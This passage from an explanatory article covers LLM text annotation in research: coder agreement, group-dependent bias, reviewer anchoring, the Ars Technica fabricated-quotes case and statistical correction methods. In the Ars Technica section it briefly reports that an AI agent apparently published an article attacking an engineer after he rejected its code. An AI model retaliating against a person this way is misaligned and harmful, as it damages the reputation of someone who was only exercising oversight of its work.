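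Pi and colleagues write that LOGOS consistently performed best on their combined measure of codebook quality, but in their results a rival program, HICode, scored higher on two of the five collections, including the failure logs. Each round of recoding made the codes more reusable but worse at describing the texts. The finished codebook records only which codes are broader than others. It cannot record causes or the order of events, both of which a theory of why something happens would need.

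### What makes a task hard

Vague definitions cause much of the trouble, but researchers can make them clearer. The Harvard coders rewrote their codebook for references to an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer rules about what to include and exclude and how to treat mixed cases. Their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves, which may explain part of the improvement. But several models' scores also rose, to between 0.54 and 0.64, even though the models had no memory of the first round. Two of the smallest models did worse with the longer instructions.

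Missing context is harder to fix with better wording. The Greek team had to explain to ChatGPT what "Tempi" meant, and a codebook cannot anticipate every such reference. The Harvard coders were not allowed to look anything up, so that people and models would have the same information. This made the comparison fair but removed an advantage that a reporter or area specialist would normally have over a model.

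A model's ability to code rare categories is hard to judge because alpha and kappa, which measure agreement between coders, become unstable when there are few positive cases. The coders chose the same label for 90% of texts on commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37.

Low agreement among people is usually a sign of these problems, and it predicts where models will struggle. For the seven concepts with better agreement, the models matched a given Harvard coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, and on 66% when they did not. Experts had difficulty too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* asked five political scientists with doctorates to code 20 texts each in their own fields. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that the models had labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that had divided the models. The exact figures are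 rough because there were so few texts, but the drop is large.

Because of this pattern, the Harvard researchers treat disagreement as a sign of ambiguity more than of model error. But according to Haman's summary, Goodall and colleagues (2026) found that models labelled ethnographic texts far too inaccurately for dependable use, even for features on which human coders agreed strongly. Ambiguity in the text is a poor explanation when people agree and the model does not.

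### Errors that depend on who is speaking

An overall score also doesn't show whose words the model gets wrong. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) draws on 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews. GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama 2 then coded English machine translations, using a definition and four worked examples for each code.

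All three models applied most codes too often. In the sociologists' labels, secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones, but in ChatGPT's they were about three times as common. For many codes, the errors also varied with characteristics of the parent or family, such as refugee status, education or the child's sex. In the sociologists' labels, refugees were more likely than hosts to have low ambitions for their child's schooling. ChatGPT's labels showed no such difference, but suggested that parents had lower ambitions when the eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' labels did not support.

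An invented example shows why errors of this kind do more damage than random ones. Suppose a researcher interviews 100 refugees and 100 hosts, and 30 refugees and 20 hosts express low ambitions. Two models each mislabel 20 of the 200 interviews. The first makes mistakes at random, at the same rate in both groups. The second misses 4 refugees who express low ambitions and wrongly flags 16 hosts who don't.

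| | Refugees | Hosts | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 30 | 20 | Refugees higher by 10 |
| Random errors | 34 | 26 | Refugees higher by 8 |
| Errors that depend on the group | 26 | 36 | Hosts higher by 10 |

Both models are 90% accurate, but the second reverses the finding. Random errors also distort the results by inflating both figures and narrowing the gap, but they don't change its direction. Interviewing more people would only make the researcher more confident in the second model's wrong answer. Statistical methods can correct such errors, but they require human labels.

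Ashwin and colleagues got better results than ChatGPT's with iQual, a method they had helped to develop, which trains a small, separate model for each code on the sociologists' labels. Its average F1 score was 0.54, against 0.41 for ChatGPT, and its errors were related to the speakers' characteristics for only one code in 19. iQual had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on nearly 600 coded interviews, while ChatGPT was given four examples per code. But a researcher who has already coded that many interviews can also use them to train models this way.

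Translation may have contributed to the bias. Interviews conducted in Rohingya were translated into Bengali and then into English, so the refugees' words may have lost more of their meaning than the hosts' before reaching the model. A newer model would not necessarily recover what was lost.

The peer-reviewed version by Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) keeps the main finding but slightly softens its recommendation of training a small model, from "probably preferable" to "may be preferable". It appeared before GPT-5 and later models, so its error rates are a poor guide to what researchers would get now. Even if newer models score higher on average, their errors may still be unevenly spread across groups, so a researcher who wants to compare groups has to check.

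### Are people the weaker coders?

The first argument for replacing human coders is usually cost. At one minute per post, a person would need about 833 hours, or nearly 21 working weeks, to code 50,000 posts. Haman calculates that several of the best low-cost models could do it for a few dollars. A project that could afford to have people code only a small sample of speeches might be able to code all of them with a model.

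People also get tired, so each crowd worker in the Harvard study received only 20 texts. Over months of coding, a team may gradually change how it understands a label. If the model version and prompt are fixed, the model at least receives the same instructions for the last text as for the first.

More surprisingly, on the seven harder concepts in the Harvard results, the models agreed with the human coders slightly more than the coders agreed with one another. This could happen if the coders shared a rough understanding of each concept but applied it less consistently than the models did. Seven concepts are too few to be sure, but *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reasonably concludes that, for tasks like these, label quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders.

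None of this shows that the labels are valid, meaning that they capture the concept the researcher wants to study. Every coder and model could consistently apply a rule that counted a speech as populist whenever it contained the word "people", but the rule would not measure populism. Replacing inconsistent coders with a consistent model does not fix a bad definition, and it may remove the disagreements that would have exposed it. Using several different models would bring back some of those disagreements. Running one model several times can also reveal ambiguous texts, though how well this works varies.

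A model's consistency also depends on keeping its settings the same. Haman's review cites Baumann and colleagues (2025), who found that routine decisions, such as which model to use and how to word the prompt, can change a study's conclusions. Someone who tries ten prompts and reports only the most striking result can produce a finding that another researcher would not get, even though each prompt gives stable answers.

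The objection also applies to human labels, since three coders can agree on the same misreading. Testing validity requires evidence from outside the coding exercise. For example, if researchers have good reason to expect negative campaigning to increase as a vote approaches, they should doubt labels that show no increase, whether people or a model assigned them.

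## Do human reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

A model that labels 95% of passages correctly still mislabels 50 in every thousand, and most newsrooms and research teams rely on a human reviewer to find those errors. Anchoring and automation bias can both make the errors harder to catch, in different ways.

Suppose a model labels a mild joke about a rival party as an "attack on opponents". A reviewer anchored by the label reads the joke carefully but notices its criticism more than its mildness. A reviewer with automation bias barely reads it because the last fifty labels were fine. Both leave the label unchanged, but telling reviewers to slow down would probably help only the second reviewer.

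### An experiment with 410 annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a model's suggestions affect coding by comparing people who saw them with people who did not. The study's 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 annotations of excerpts from recorded community conversations in New York and Boston. The New York conversations took place in 2022 and dealt with vaccine decisions and local support during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Boston conversations took place before the 2021 mayoral election and dealt with problems in marginalised communities. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts per city. The New York codebook had 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for people who had influenced the speaker's health decisions.

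A control group worked without suggestions. For the New York excerpts, three other groups received GPT-4's labels in different forms:

- as a line of text headed "Suggested tags";
- as the same text, with a statement that the tags came from AI;
- as answers already highlighted on the form.

The researchers repeated the plain-text version with another model, Llama 3.1 70B, and also tried it with GPT-4 on the Boston excerpts.

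The researchers had predicted, before collecting the data, that suggestions would make people faster, but they found no sign of this. On the New York excerpts, people without suggestions took an average of 54 seconds per item. Those with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 seconds when the answers were already highlighted and about 78 when they appeared as text, and those with Llama's took 91. In Boston, the average rose from 72 seconds without suggestions to 84 with them. The experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down, because the groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which accounts for some of the extra time. But it gives a newsroom little reason to expect that checking labels one by one will be quicker than assigning them.

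People who had help with the New York excerpts felt more confident and thought they understood the task and the community better. They did no better or worse on simple comprehension questions about the task, which people failed about 12% of the time. Inattention is therefore a less likely explanation for what happened to their labels, although performance on easy questions is weak evidence of how carefully people treat difficult ones.

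The annotators' labels became much closer to GPT-4's. The table shows the share of GPT-4's suggested labels for the New York excerpts that the five annotators also chose, depending on how many of them had to agree.

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

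The ranges span three groups, each shown the suggestions in a different way. Disclosing that the suggestions came from AI did not noticeably change how helpful people found them, and acceptance was high in all three groups. An "AI-generated" label is therefore unlikely to protect a reviewer from anchoring.

The jump from 40% to more than 80% exaggerates how far each person moved, because majority voting magnifies a shared influence. If five people each independently have a 45% chance of choosing a label, at least three will choose it about 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance by 25 percentage points, to 70%, a majority will choose the label about 84% of the time, more than twice as often. Researchers often use several annotators because their individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but the mistakes don't cancel out when the same suggestion has influenced all of them.

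Some of the shift in labels may have been an improvement. A person who has to consider 20 labels for every excerpt will overlook some, and a suggestion can remind her of one that fits. Schroeder and colleagues used the unassisted crowd's labels as their standard, but those annotators often disagreed with one another. Community workers had also labelled quotes from these conversations, and using their labels for comparison might have shown whether the assisted or unassisted annotators were closer to what the codebook's creators meant.

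The change would have altered the findings, whether for better or worse. Without suggestions, a majority chose "Basing decisions on data" as a motive for health decisions in 4 of the 200 New York excerpts, compared with 19 when GPT-4's suggestions appeared as plain text. A city health department reading the second set of results would think evidence mattered to many more speakers.

### How reviewed labels inflate a model's score

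Researchers often summarise a model's performance on a label with the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example of the 100 speech paragraphs, five promise a tax cut. The model finds four of them and wrongly flags two other paragraphs. Its precision is 0.67 (4/6), its recall is 0.80 (4/5), and its F1 is 0.73. Unlike accuracy, F1 does not count the 93 paragraphs that the model correctly did not flag.

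Now suppose the reference labels come from a reviewer who has seen the model's answers. She rejects one of the false alarms, accepts the other and doesn't notice the promise that the model missed. Her labels again contain five promises, but the model flagged all five. Its precision is now 5/6, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.91. The score has risen without any change in the model, because the reviewer accepted one of its mistakes and overlooked another.

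Schroeder and colleagues measured this circular effect by scoring the same GPT-4 labels for the New York excerpts twice, first against labels from people who had worked alone and then against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text.

| Label | F1 against unassisted people | F1 against people who saw the suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
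| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Basing decisions on data | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Discussion of a post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Average of all 20 labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Llama's average rose by almost the same amount, from 0.44 to 0.79. GPT-4's score rose most, by 0.56, for health education and support, where its score against people working alone was the second lowest of all 20 labels. A researcher who saw only the second column would conclude that GPT-4 could handle this label, although it seems to have used the label differently from the people working alone.

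Agreement between reviewers can be inflated in the same way. Two editors who both approve a model's summary provide weaker confirmation than two who separately summarise the article and make the same points.

### When people give their own answer first

In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had 124 crowd workers each read three short news items and classify their political leaning as left, centre or right. The workers then saw GPT-4o's label for each item, with an explanation, and classified the item again. Half received a one-sentence explanation and half a longer one in three points.

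People agreed with GPT-4o's label 61% of the time before seeing it and 72% of the time afterwards. They changed only 51 of their 372 answers. Of the 144 answers that had differed from the model's, they changed 42 to match it.

The researchers compared all the answers with the leaning that the website AllSides assigns to each item's publisher. This standard is a convention, since a left-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral article, but it comes from outside the experiment. GPT-4o matched the AllSides leaning for 49% of the items that people judged. People matched it 47% of the time both before and after they saw the model's label. According to the published counts, people changed 19 answers to match the publisher's label, changed 19 matching answers to non-matching ones, and replaced 13 non-matching answers with other non-matching ones.

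People's confidence nevertheless rose from 5.3 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale, by the same amount whether or not GPT-4o had matched the publisher's label. No group judged the items twice without AI, so some of that increase may come from reading the item a second time.

Longer explanations had more influence. People changed 37 of 186 answers after a detailed explanation and 14 of 186 after a brief one, so the odds of changing were about three times as high. Wang and colleagues generated the two kinds separately, and the model's label also differed for 8 of the 60 news items, but the result held without those items. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only 51 changes in total. One participant wrote that the AI could take "an unbiased view", which the participant couldn't do because of their feelings about Trump. That trust was hard to justify, since GPT-4o's labels matched the publishers'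 about as often as the participants' did.

### When a reviewer makes the results worse

A reviewer can correct a model's mistakes but can also make correct answers wrong. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 items correctly, and a reviewer working alone would label 850 correctly. When she reviews the model's labels, she fixes 25 of the 50 mistakes but makes 30 correct labels wrong, which leaves 945 correct. That is far more than she would have got right alone, but 5 fewer than the team would have had without the review.

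A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues fits this pattern. It found that human-AI pairs usually beat people alone, but not whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. In more than 95% of the systems it covers, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

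The type of task mattered too. When people had to choose from fixed options, as coders do, pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27. In open-ended tasks such as writing, pairs did better by 0.19, but that average is based on 34 measurements and could be due to chance.

This suggests that, for coding, who reviews the model's work matters more than whether anyone does. Recent models agree with careful but untrained readers about as well as those readers agree with one another, so another untrained reader may correct little. But a specialist who recognises an allusion, or a reporter who attended the speech, has information that the model lacks.

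*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the shortfall against the better partner working alone disappears in the 2024 data when you count only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that newer systems were solving the problem. But Vaccaro and colleagues found the shortfall again in *AutoAnalysis*, the update that covers 420 papers on generative AI.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, a reply to the original meta-analysis, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and attributed its findings to the design of the experiments. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers, so they could not learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback.

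Human-AI pairs that received feedback beat the better partner by an estimated 0.12, and pairs without feedback fell short by 0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, pairs without feedback did clearly worse than the better partner, by 0.31. Pairs with feedback did better by 0.30, but that gain is uncertain because it comes from only 24 measurements. No study varied feedback within a single experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

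Explanations may mainly lead people to follow the model more often, which would reconcile findings that appear contradictory. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, *AutoAnalysis* found that they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, and Berger and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people got no feedback. Following a model that is usually right gives better results than working alone, but it doesn't help people spot its mistakes. The experiment on political news is consistent with this, since longer explanations changed more answers without bringing them closer to the publishers' labels.

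An editor gets little of the feedback that Berger and colleagues have in mind. She hears about a mistake when a reader or a source complains. If she approves a wrong summary and nobody notices, she will probably count it as a success.

### Crowd workers, experts and editors

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers may be easier to influence than professionals. Crowd workers usually have no connection with the material and little reason to question a plausible label. In the political news study, two trained researchers classified the 60 items and matched the publishers' labels 90% and 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the participants. Knowing how the team had assembled the collection may have helped the researchers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the participants found the task very hard. People who know what they are looking for might have rejected more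 of GPT-4o's answers.

Crowd workers also benefit less from AI than other participants do, according to *AutoAnalysis*. Experiments on crowd workers could therefore understate how much a model helps professionals and overstate how easily it misleads them.

Professionals can apparently trust AI too little as well as too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their average performance. It also describes a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) in which consultants using AI completed 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster on work that suited it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct on a task just beyond its abilities. Schroeder and colleagues cite an experiment closer to text coding, in which Choi and colleagues (2024) found that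 analysts drew up different lists of topics depending on whether they had seen a model's list.

None of these experiments reproduces an editor's job. A crowd worker labels 20 excerpts in one session of about half an hour, while an editor may check the same tool's output every day for a year, with a deadline and other work to do. She can also call a source, and she has more reason to check because a published error could damage her career. She also sees fewer errors. In the political news study, GPT-4o's label differed from the publisher's about half the time, so participants often had reason to doubt it. An editor whose tool gets one summary in 200 wrong would go long stretches with nothing to correct, and a half-hour session cannot show how attentively she would read after months of that.

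The experiments on labels also provide little evidence about factual checking. There is a right answer to whether a quotation appears in a document, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an article leans left.

### The invented quotations at Ars Technica

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about the engineer Scott Shambaugh. An AI agent had apparently published an article attacking him after he rejected code it had submitted. The story attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never said or written.

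Harrison Dupré relays the reporter's social media account in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. The reporter, Benj Edwards, said he was working from bed with a fever when he tried an experimental AI tool that was supposed to extract exact quotations from source material for his outline. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he mistook for a direct quotation. He said that he and his co-author had written the text of the article themselves.

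Nobody compared the quotations with their supposed source in time. Techdirt reproduces Shambaugh's complaint that Ars had not contacted him and that the quotations it attributed to his blog post were not in the post. Searching the post for each quotation would have taken a minute or two, and a message to Shambaugh would probably have exposed them as well.

Having a second author did not prevent the error. Edwards said that his co-author, Kyle Orland, had no part in it. A colleague who sees a quotation in a draft, or an editor who sees it in the finished piece, will normally assume that the reporter copied it from a source. If an invented quotation sounds like the speaker and suits the story, neither has a reason to check it.

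Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) acknowledges that publishing the quotations was inconsistent with the site's written policy, which TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* describes as requiring clear labels on AI-generated material. Such a rule works only if the journalist knows the material is AI-generated. Edwards believed he had the engineer's own words, so he saw nothing to label. A rule requiring review of all AI output would have failed for the same reason, but a rule that someone must check every quotation, whatever its source, would have covered this case.

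MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* says Ars issued a retraction the same Friday, but TheWrap says the story came down two days later. Ars reviewed its recent work, found no other problems and called the incident isolated. Edwards no longer worked there by the end of the month.

The details of what went wrong come mainly from Edwards, and one case cannot show how often such errors reach readers. In this case, the man who was misquoted spotted the false quotations, and he had every reason to read the story closely. If the story had instead attributed an invented sentence to an official in a 300-page report, the error might have gone unnoticed and the story might still be online.

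### Designs for better review

Recording reviewers' own answers before they see the model's is the most direct protection against anchoring. In the political news study, reviewers kept most of their first answers after seeing the model's, but no group saw the model's label from the start, so the study cannot show how much influence this order prevents. Its agreement figures look much better than those for the New York excerpts, where acceptance of the suggestions more than doubled, but the two studies used different tasks and counted agreement differently.

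Having the reviewer code each passage before she sees the model's suggestion has a second benefit, even if she then accepts the suggestion. If the team keeps her first answers, it can score the model against labels the model did not influence, and can see which changes of mind improved the result. The drawback is more work, because she has to code every passage in full before she starts checking.

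A supervisor can test a reviewer by adding known mistakes to a batch and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 12 of 20, she is catching about 60%. If she also corrected 30 real mistakes in the same batch, there were probably about 50 real mistakes to begin with, and about 20 remain. The estimate is rough, since finding 12 of 20 is consistent with a true rate from 36% to 81%. It will also be too optimistic if the planted mistakes are easier to notice than the real ones, for example misspelt names rather than slightly altered quotations.

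Telling the reviewer afterwards which planted errors she missed would give her feedback that most experiments and newsrooms don't provide. Results from Berger and colleagues offer some indirect support for this, linking better performance to learning the right answers, though not to planted errors in particular. The method suits a research dataset better than a newsroom on deadline, where a planted mistake that nobody removes could be published.

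Another approach is to run two or more models and have people review the passages that the models label differently. The Harvard comparison suggests that this helps find ambiguous texts, since experts agreed with one another much less often on texts that had divided the models. It is less reliable for finding mistakes, because models can agree on a reading that people wouldn't choose. On the New York excerpts, Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an average F1 of 0.62, while neither model scored above 0.47 against people who had worked alone. Having people read a random sample of the passages on which the models agree, without seeing the labels, would help reveal these shared mistakes.

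Wang and colleagues propose, but have not tested, changes to what the reviewer sees. The software could display the model's confidence and flag anything below 0.65 for closer review, or present the case for left, centre and right side by side. Displaying confidence may not help, since the 2024 meta-analysis found that showing people an AI system's confidence had no significant effect on results. Presenting all three cases seems more likely to reduce anchoring, because the reviewer doesn't see a single answer first, but it triples the amount they have to read.

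The best way to check quotations, names and figures is against the original source. The reviewer lists each one, finds it in the document or recording, and compares the wording and surrounding context. She then doesn't have to judge whether a sentence sounds right, a judgement that fluent text distorts. Software can do some of this checking. DeTAILS, the program for analysing Reddit posts, already discards any quotation that doesn't match the original word for word. A similar tool with access to Shambaugh's blog post would have rejected the invented quotations.

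A quotation can match its source and still mislead if the writer has cut the sentence that qualified it, so a reviewer also has to read the surrounding passage. Tracing each sentence of a summary back to the source won't reveal what the summary leaves out. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the source, note the important points and check whether they appear in the draft.

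## How much independent human coding does a study need?

Reviewing a model's labels one by one makes sense when each label matters, such as when a newspaper will print it beside the paragraph. A researcher usually wants a total or a comparison, such as the share of populist paragraphs or whether one party is more populist than another. She can leave most of the model's mistakes in place if people independently code a random sample and she uses their labels to correct the total. A few hundred passages may be enough for a common category that the model detects well. Rare categories take more work, and the model helps less with them.

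### Why accurate labels can give a wrong answer

Treating all of a model's labels as correct can make a study's confidence intervals unreliable, even if the model was 90% accurate on a small test sample. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated this in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. With labels that were 90% accurate, the 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95 studies out of 100, contained it in only 40.

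Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, looked for the same problem in real data. They collected 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt.

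A difference counted as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The researchers treated the result from the human labels as correct, and the table shows how often the models' labels led to a different result.

| Source of labels | Found a difference that human labels did not show | Missed a difference that human labels showed | Reversed the difference | Overall risk |
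|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, so it weights hypotheses with and without a real difference equally. By this measure, the smallest model was hardly better than random labels.

A high score did not guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had a weighted F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Weighted F1 averages the scores for all categories but gives common ones more weight, so it can hide poor performance on a rare category. It can also hide mistakes that are more common for one group of speakers, as in the interviews with Rohingya refugees.

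Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intends it. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where human labels did show a difference, at least one combination missed it for 98% of the hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68%. These figures are high partly because each task had at least 90 combinations. With only the seven best models, a researcher could still invent a difference for 70% of the hypotheses and hide one for 68%.

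### How far to trust the 31%

*Language Model Hacking*, an essay responding to the study, accepts that the choice of model and prompt can change results a great deal. But it points out that human labels can be wrong too, and that a good model may sometimes be more reliable than crowd workers. It also questions many of the study's hypotheses, because just over half came from splitting the texts automatically, for example by whether they contained a certain word, and few researchers would have had a reason to test those.

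The 5% threshold also inflates the risk. If the p-value is 4.9% with human labels and 5.1% with a model's labels, the study counts an error although the two results are almost the same. The 31% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many published findings are wrong. It is also out of date, because the tests include no model from 2026.

Baumann and colleagues also found no link between how well human coders agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions on it. But they had removed the texts on which coders disagreed, which left perfect agreement on many tasks and little variation in agreement to study. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* kept such texts and tried 64 prompts on each model. The models' labels generally changed more from prompt to prompt on texts the human coders had disagreed on. So poor agreement among human coders is still a warning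 sign, but good agreement does not make a model's labels safe to use unchecked.

### Correcting the model's total

Two closely related methods use a human-coded sample to correct a model's total. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave one its name, and Egami and colleagues call theirs design-based supervised learning. In both, people code a random sample without seeing the model's labels, because reviewers who have seen them tend to keep them. The researcher then measures the gap between the model's labels and the human labels in the sample and uses it to correct the model's total for the whole collection. Survey statisticians made such corrections long before language models existed.

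For the share of texts in a category, the estimate is:

estimate = w × mean(f, corpus) + mean(Y − w × f, sample)

Here f is the model's label and Y is the human label, each 1 if the category is present and 0 if it is absent. The corpus is the whole collection. The weight w sets how much the model contributes. If w is 0, the estimate comes from the human sample alone, and if w is 1, the researcher subtracts the full gap from the model's total.

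*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any weight chosen in advance gives the right answer on average, even if the model is biased. On average, the second part of the formula subtracts whatever error the model adds in the first part. The weight affects only the estimate's precision, and *PPI++* (2023) shows how to calculate the best weight.

### A rare category

Suppose a model labels 5,000 paragraphs and calls 7% of them populist. People independently code a random sample of 500.

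| | Model: populist | Model: not populist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: populist | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| People: not populist | 25 | 460 | 485 |
| Total | 35 | 465 | 500 |

The model's labels match the human coding on 94% of the paragraphs, but it labels more than twice as many paragraphs populist as people do. With w = 1, the correction is (15 − 35)/500, or −4 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 7% to 3%.

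The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value because of random sampling. Here it is the standard deviation of Y − w × f divided by the square root of 500. The exact figure would be slightly smaller because the sample covers a tenth of the corpus. With w = 1, Y − f is 1 for five paragraphs, −1 for 25 and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 30/500 − 0.04², or 0.0584, and the standard error is √(0.0584/500), or 1.08 percentage points.

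The human sample alone also gives 3%, with a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97/500), or 0.76 points. The fully corrected estimate is less precise. It is only as precise as an estimate from about 250 human-coded paragraphs without a model, so half the coders' work is wasted. This happens because the model and the coders disagree on 30 paragraphs, while the coders find only 15 populist ones, which makes the gap between model and coders harder to estimate than the share of populist paragraphs.

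A smaller weight solves this. People called 29% of the flagged paragraphs populist (10 of 35) and about 1% of the others (5 of 465). The unrounded difference, about 0.27, is the best weight, and it lowers the standard error to 0.70 percentage points. The estimate is still 3% because the model happened to flag 7% of both the sample and the corpus. If it had flagged 9% of the sample, the sample would probably contain too many populist paragraphs, and the formula would lower the estimate by about half a percentage point.

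Without the model, people would need to code about 600 paragraphs to reach a standard error of 0.70, so the model's 5,000 labels have saved them only about 100 paragraphs of coding.

### A common category

Now suppose 61% of paragraphs are political agenda and 39% are criticism, roughly the split in the Greek speeches. The model mislabels one paragraph in ten, with equal numbers of errors in each direction. With 500 human labels and w = 1, the standard error is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 for the human sample alone. To match that without the model, people would have to code almost 1,200 paragraphs. The best weight, about 0.79, lowers the standard error to 1.3 points.

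This model is less accurate than the one that looked for populism, at 90% against 94%, but it is far more useful. What matters is r, the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. The number of human labels a study needs for a 95% interval of plus or minus E is roughly:

n = (1.96/E)² × p × (1 − p) × (1 − r²)

Here p is the share of texts in the category, and r² is about 0.17 for populism and 0.62 for the common category. Without a model, r² is 0.

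| Category | Margin of error | Human labels without the model | Human labels with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populist, 3% | ±1 point | 1,120 | 930 |
| Agenda, 61% | ±3 points | 1,020 | 380 |

These numbers are for one overall share. If a researcher divides her sample equally between two parties and compares them, the standard error of the difference is about twice that of the overall share, so she needs about four times as many labels to get the same margin of error.

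*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts should typically code 5–10% of a corpus. This rule can mislead, because precision depends mainly on the number of labels and much less on their share of the corpus. Five per cent of 1,000 paragraphs is 50, and a category that makes up 3% of the corpus would appear in only one or two of them. Five per cent of a million paragraphs is 50,000, far more than most studies need. Researchers can choose a better number by first coding a small pilot sample to estimate p and r. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for planning studies that use these corrections.

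### Choosing what people read

A simple random sample is inefficient for a rare category, because coders spend most of their time on paragraphs where it is absent. Design-based supervised learning allows some texts a better chance of selection than others, as long as the researcher knows every text's chance and none is zero. It has four steps:

1. The researcher sets each text's chance of selection, π, draws the sample and has people code it.
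2. A statistical model learns from the sample to predict the human label from the language model's label and any other useful information. Its prediction for a text is g.
3. Each text that people did not code receives the value g. Each text they did code receives g + (Y − g)/π.
4. The researcher uses these values instead of labels to calculate a share or to compare groups.

In the populism example, every paragraph has a 0.1 chance of selection, and g is 0.29 for a flagged paragraph. A flagged paragraph gets 0.29 if nobody coded it. It gets 0.29 + 0.71/0.1, or about 7.4, if a person confirmed it, and about −2.6 if a person rejected it. These values make no sense as labels for single paragraphs, but on average they add up to the right total. In this simple case, the result is essentially the same as using the best weight.

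*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a study of software that redacts details such as names and race from documents, had a model assess 4,879 documents and a person assess 103 of them. A document under 250 words had about a 3.8% chance of being selected for human assessment, and a longer one about 0.7%. In the correction, each short document in the sample therefore stood for about 26 documents and each long one for about 140. Favoring short documents saves coding time, but a single unusual long document can then change the result a good deal.

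In the populism example, suppose people code 125 of the 350 flagged paragraphs and 375 of the 4,650 others, chosen at random within each group. If they find populism at the same rates as before, the standard error falls from 0.70 to 0.57 points with the same number of labels (500). The model is thus more useful for deciding what people read than for adding its own labels to the total. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a model's risk scores this way, only to choose the sample and never as labels. People still need to code some unflagged paragraphs, because these include a third of the populist ones in the example.

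Researchers can also keep the model's probabilities instead of only its labels. A label of "populist" looks the same whether the model put the chance at 51% or 99%, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the full probabilities can make the corrected result materially more precise.

### Does the correction work in practice?

Egami and colleagues tested their method on existing datasets with only 100 expert labels each. On a misinformation task, the model was 78% accurate, and its uncorrected estimate was off by 9 percentage points. The correction removed this bias and gave a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model was only 57% accurate, using it with the correction only slightly reduced the typical error, from 5.0 points for the expert labels alone to 4.9.

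Baumann and colleagues report less encouraging results. In their tests, using 100 human labels alone produced false differences about 10% of the time, while combining human and model labels without correction did so 30–38% of the time. Design-based supervised learning considerably reduced these false differences, but it and a similar method missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall risk of error, about 20%.

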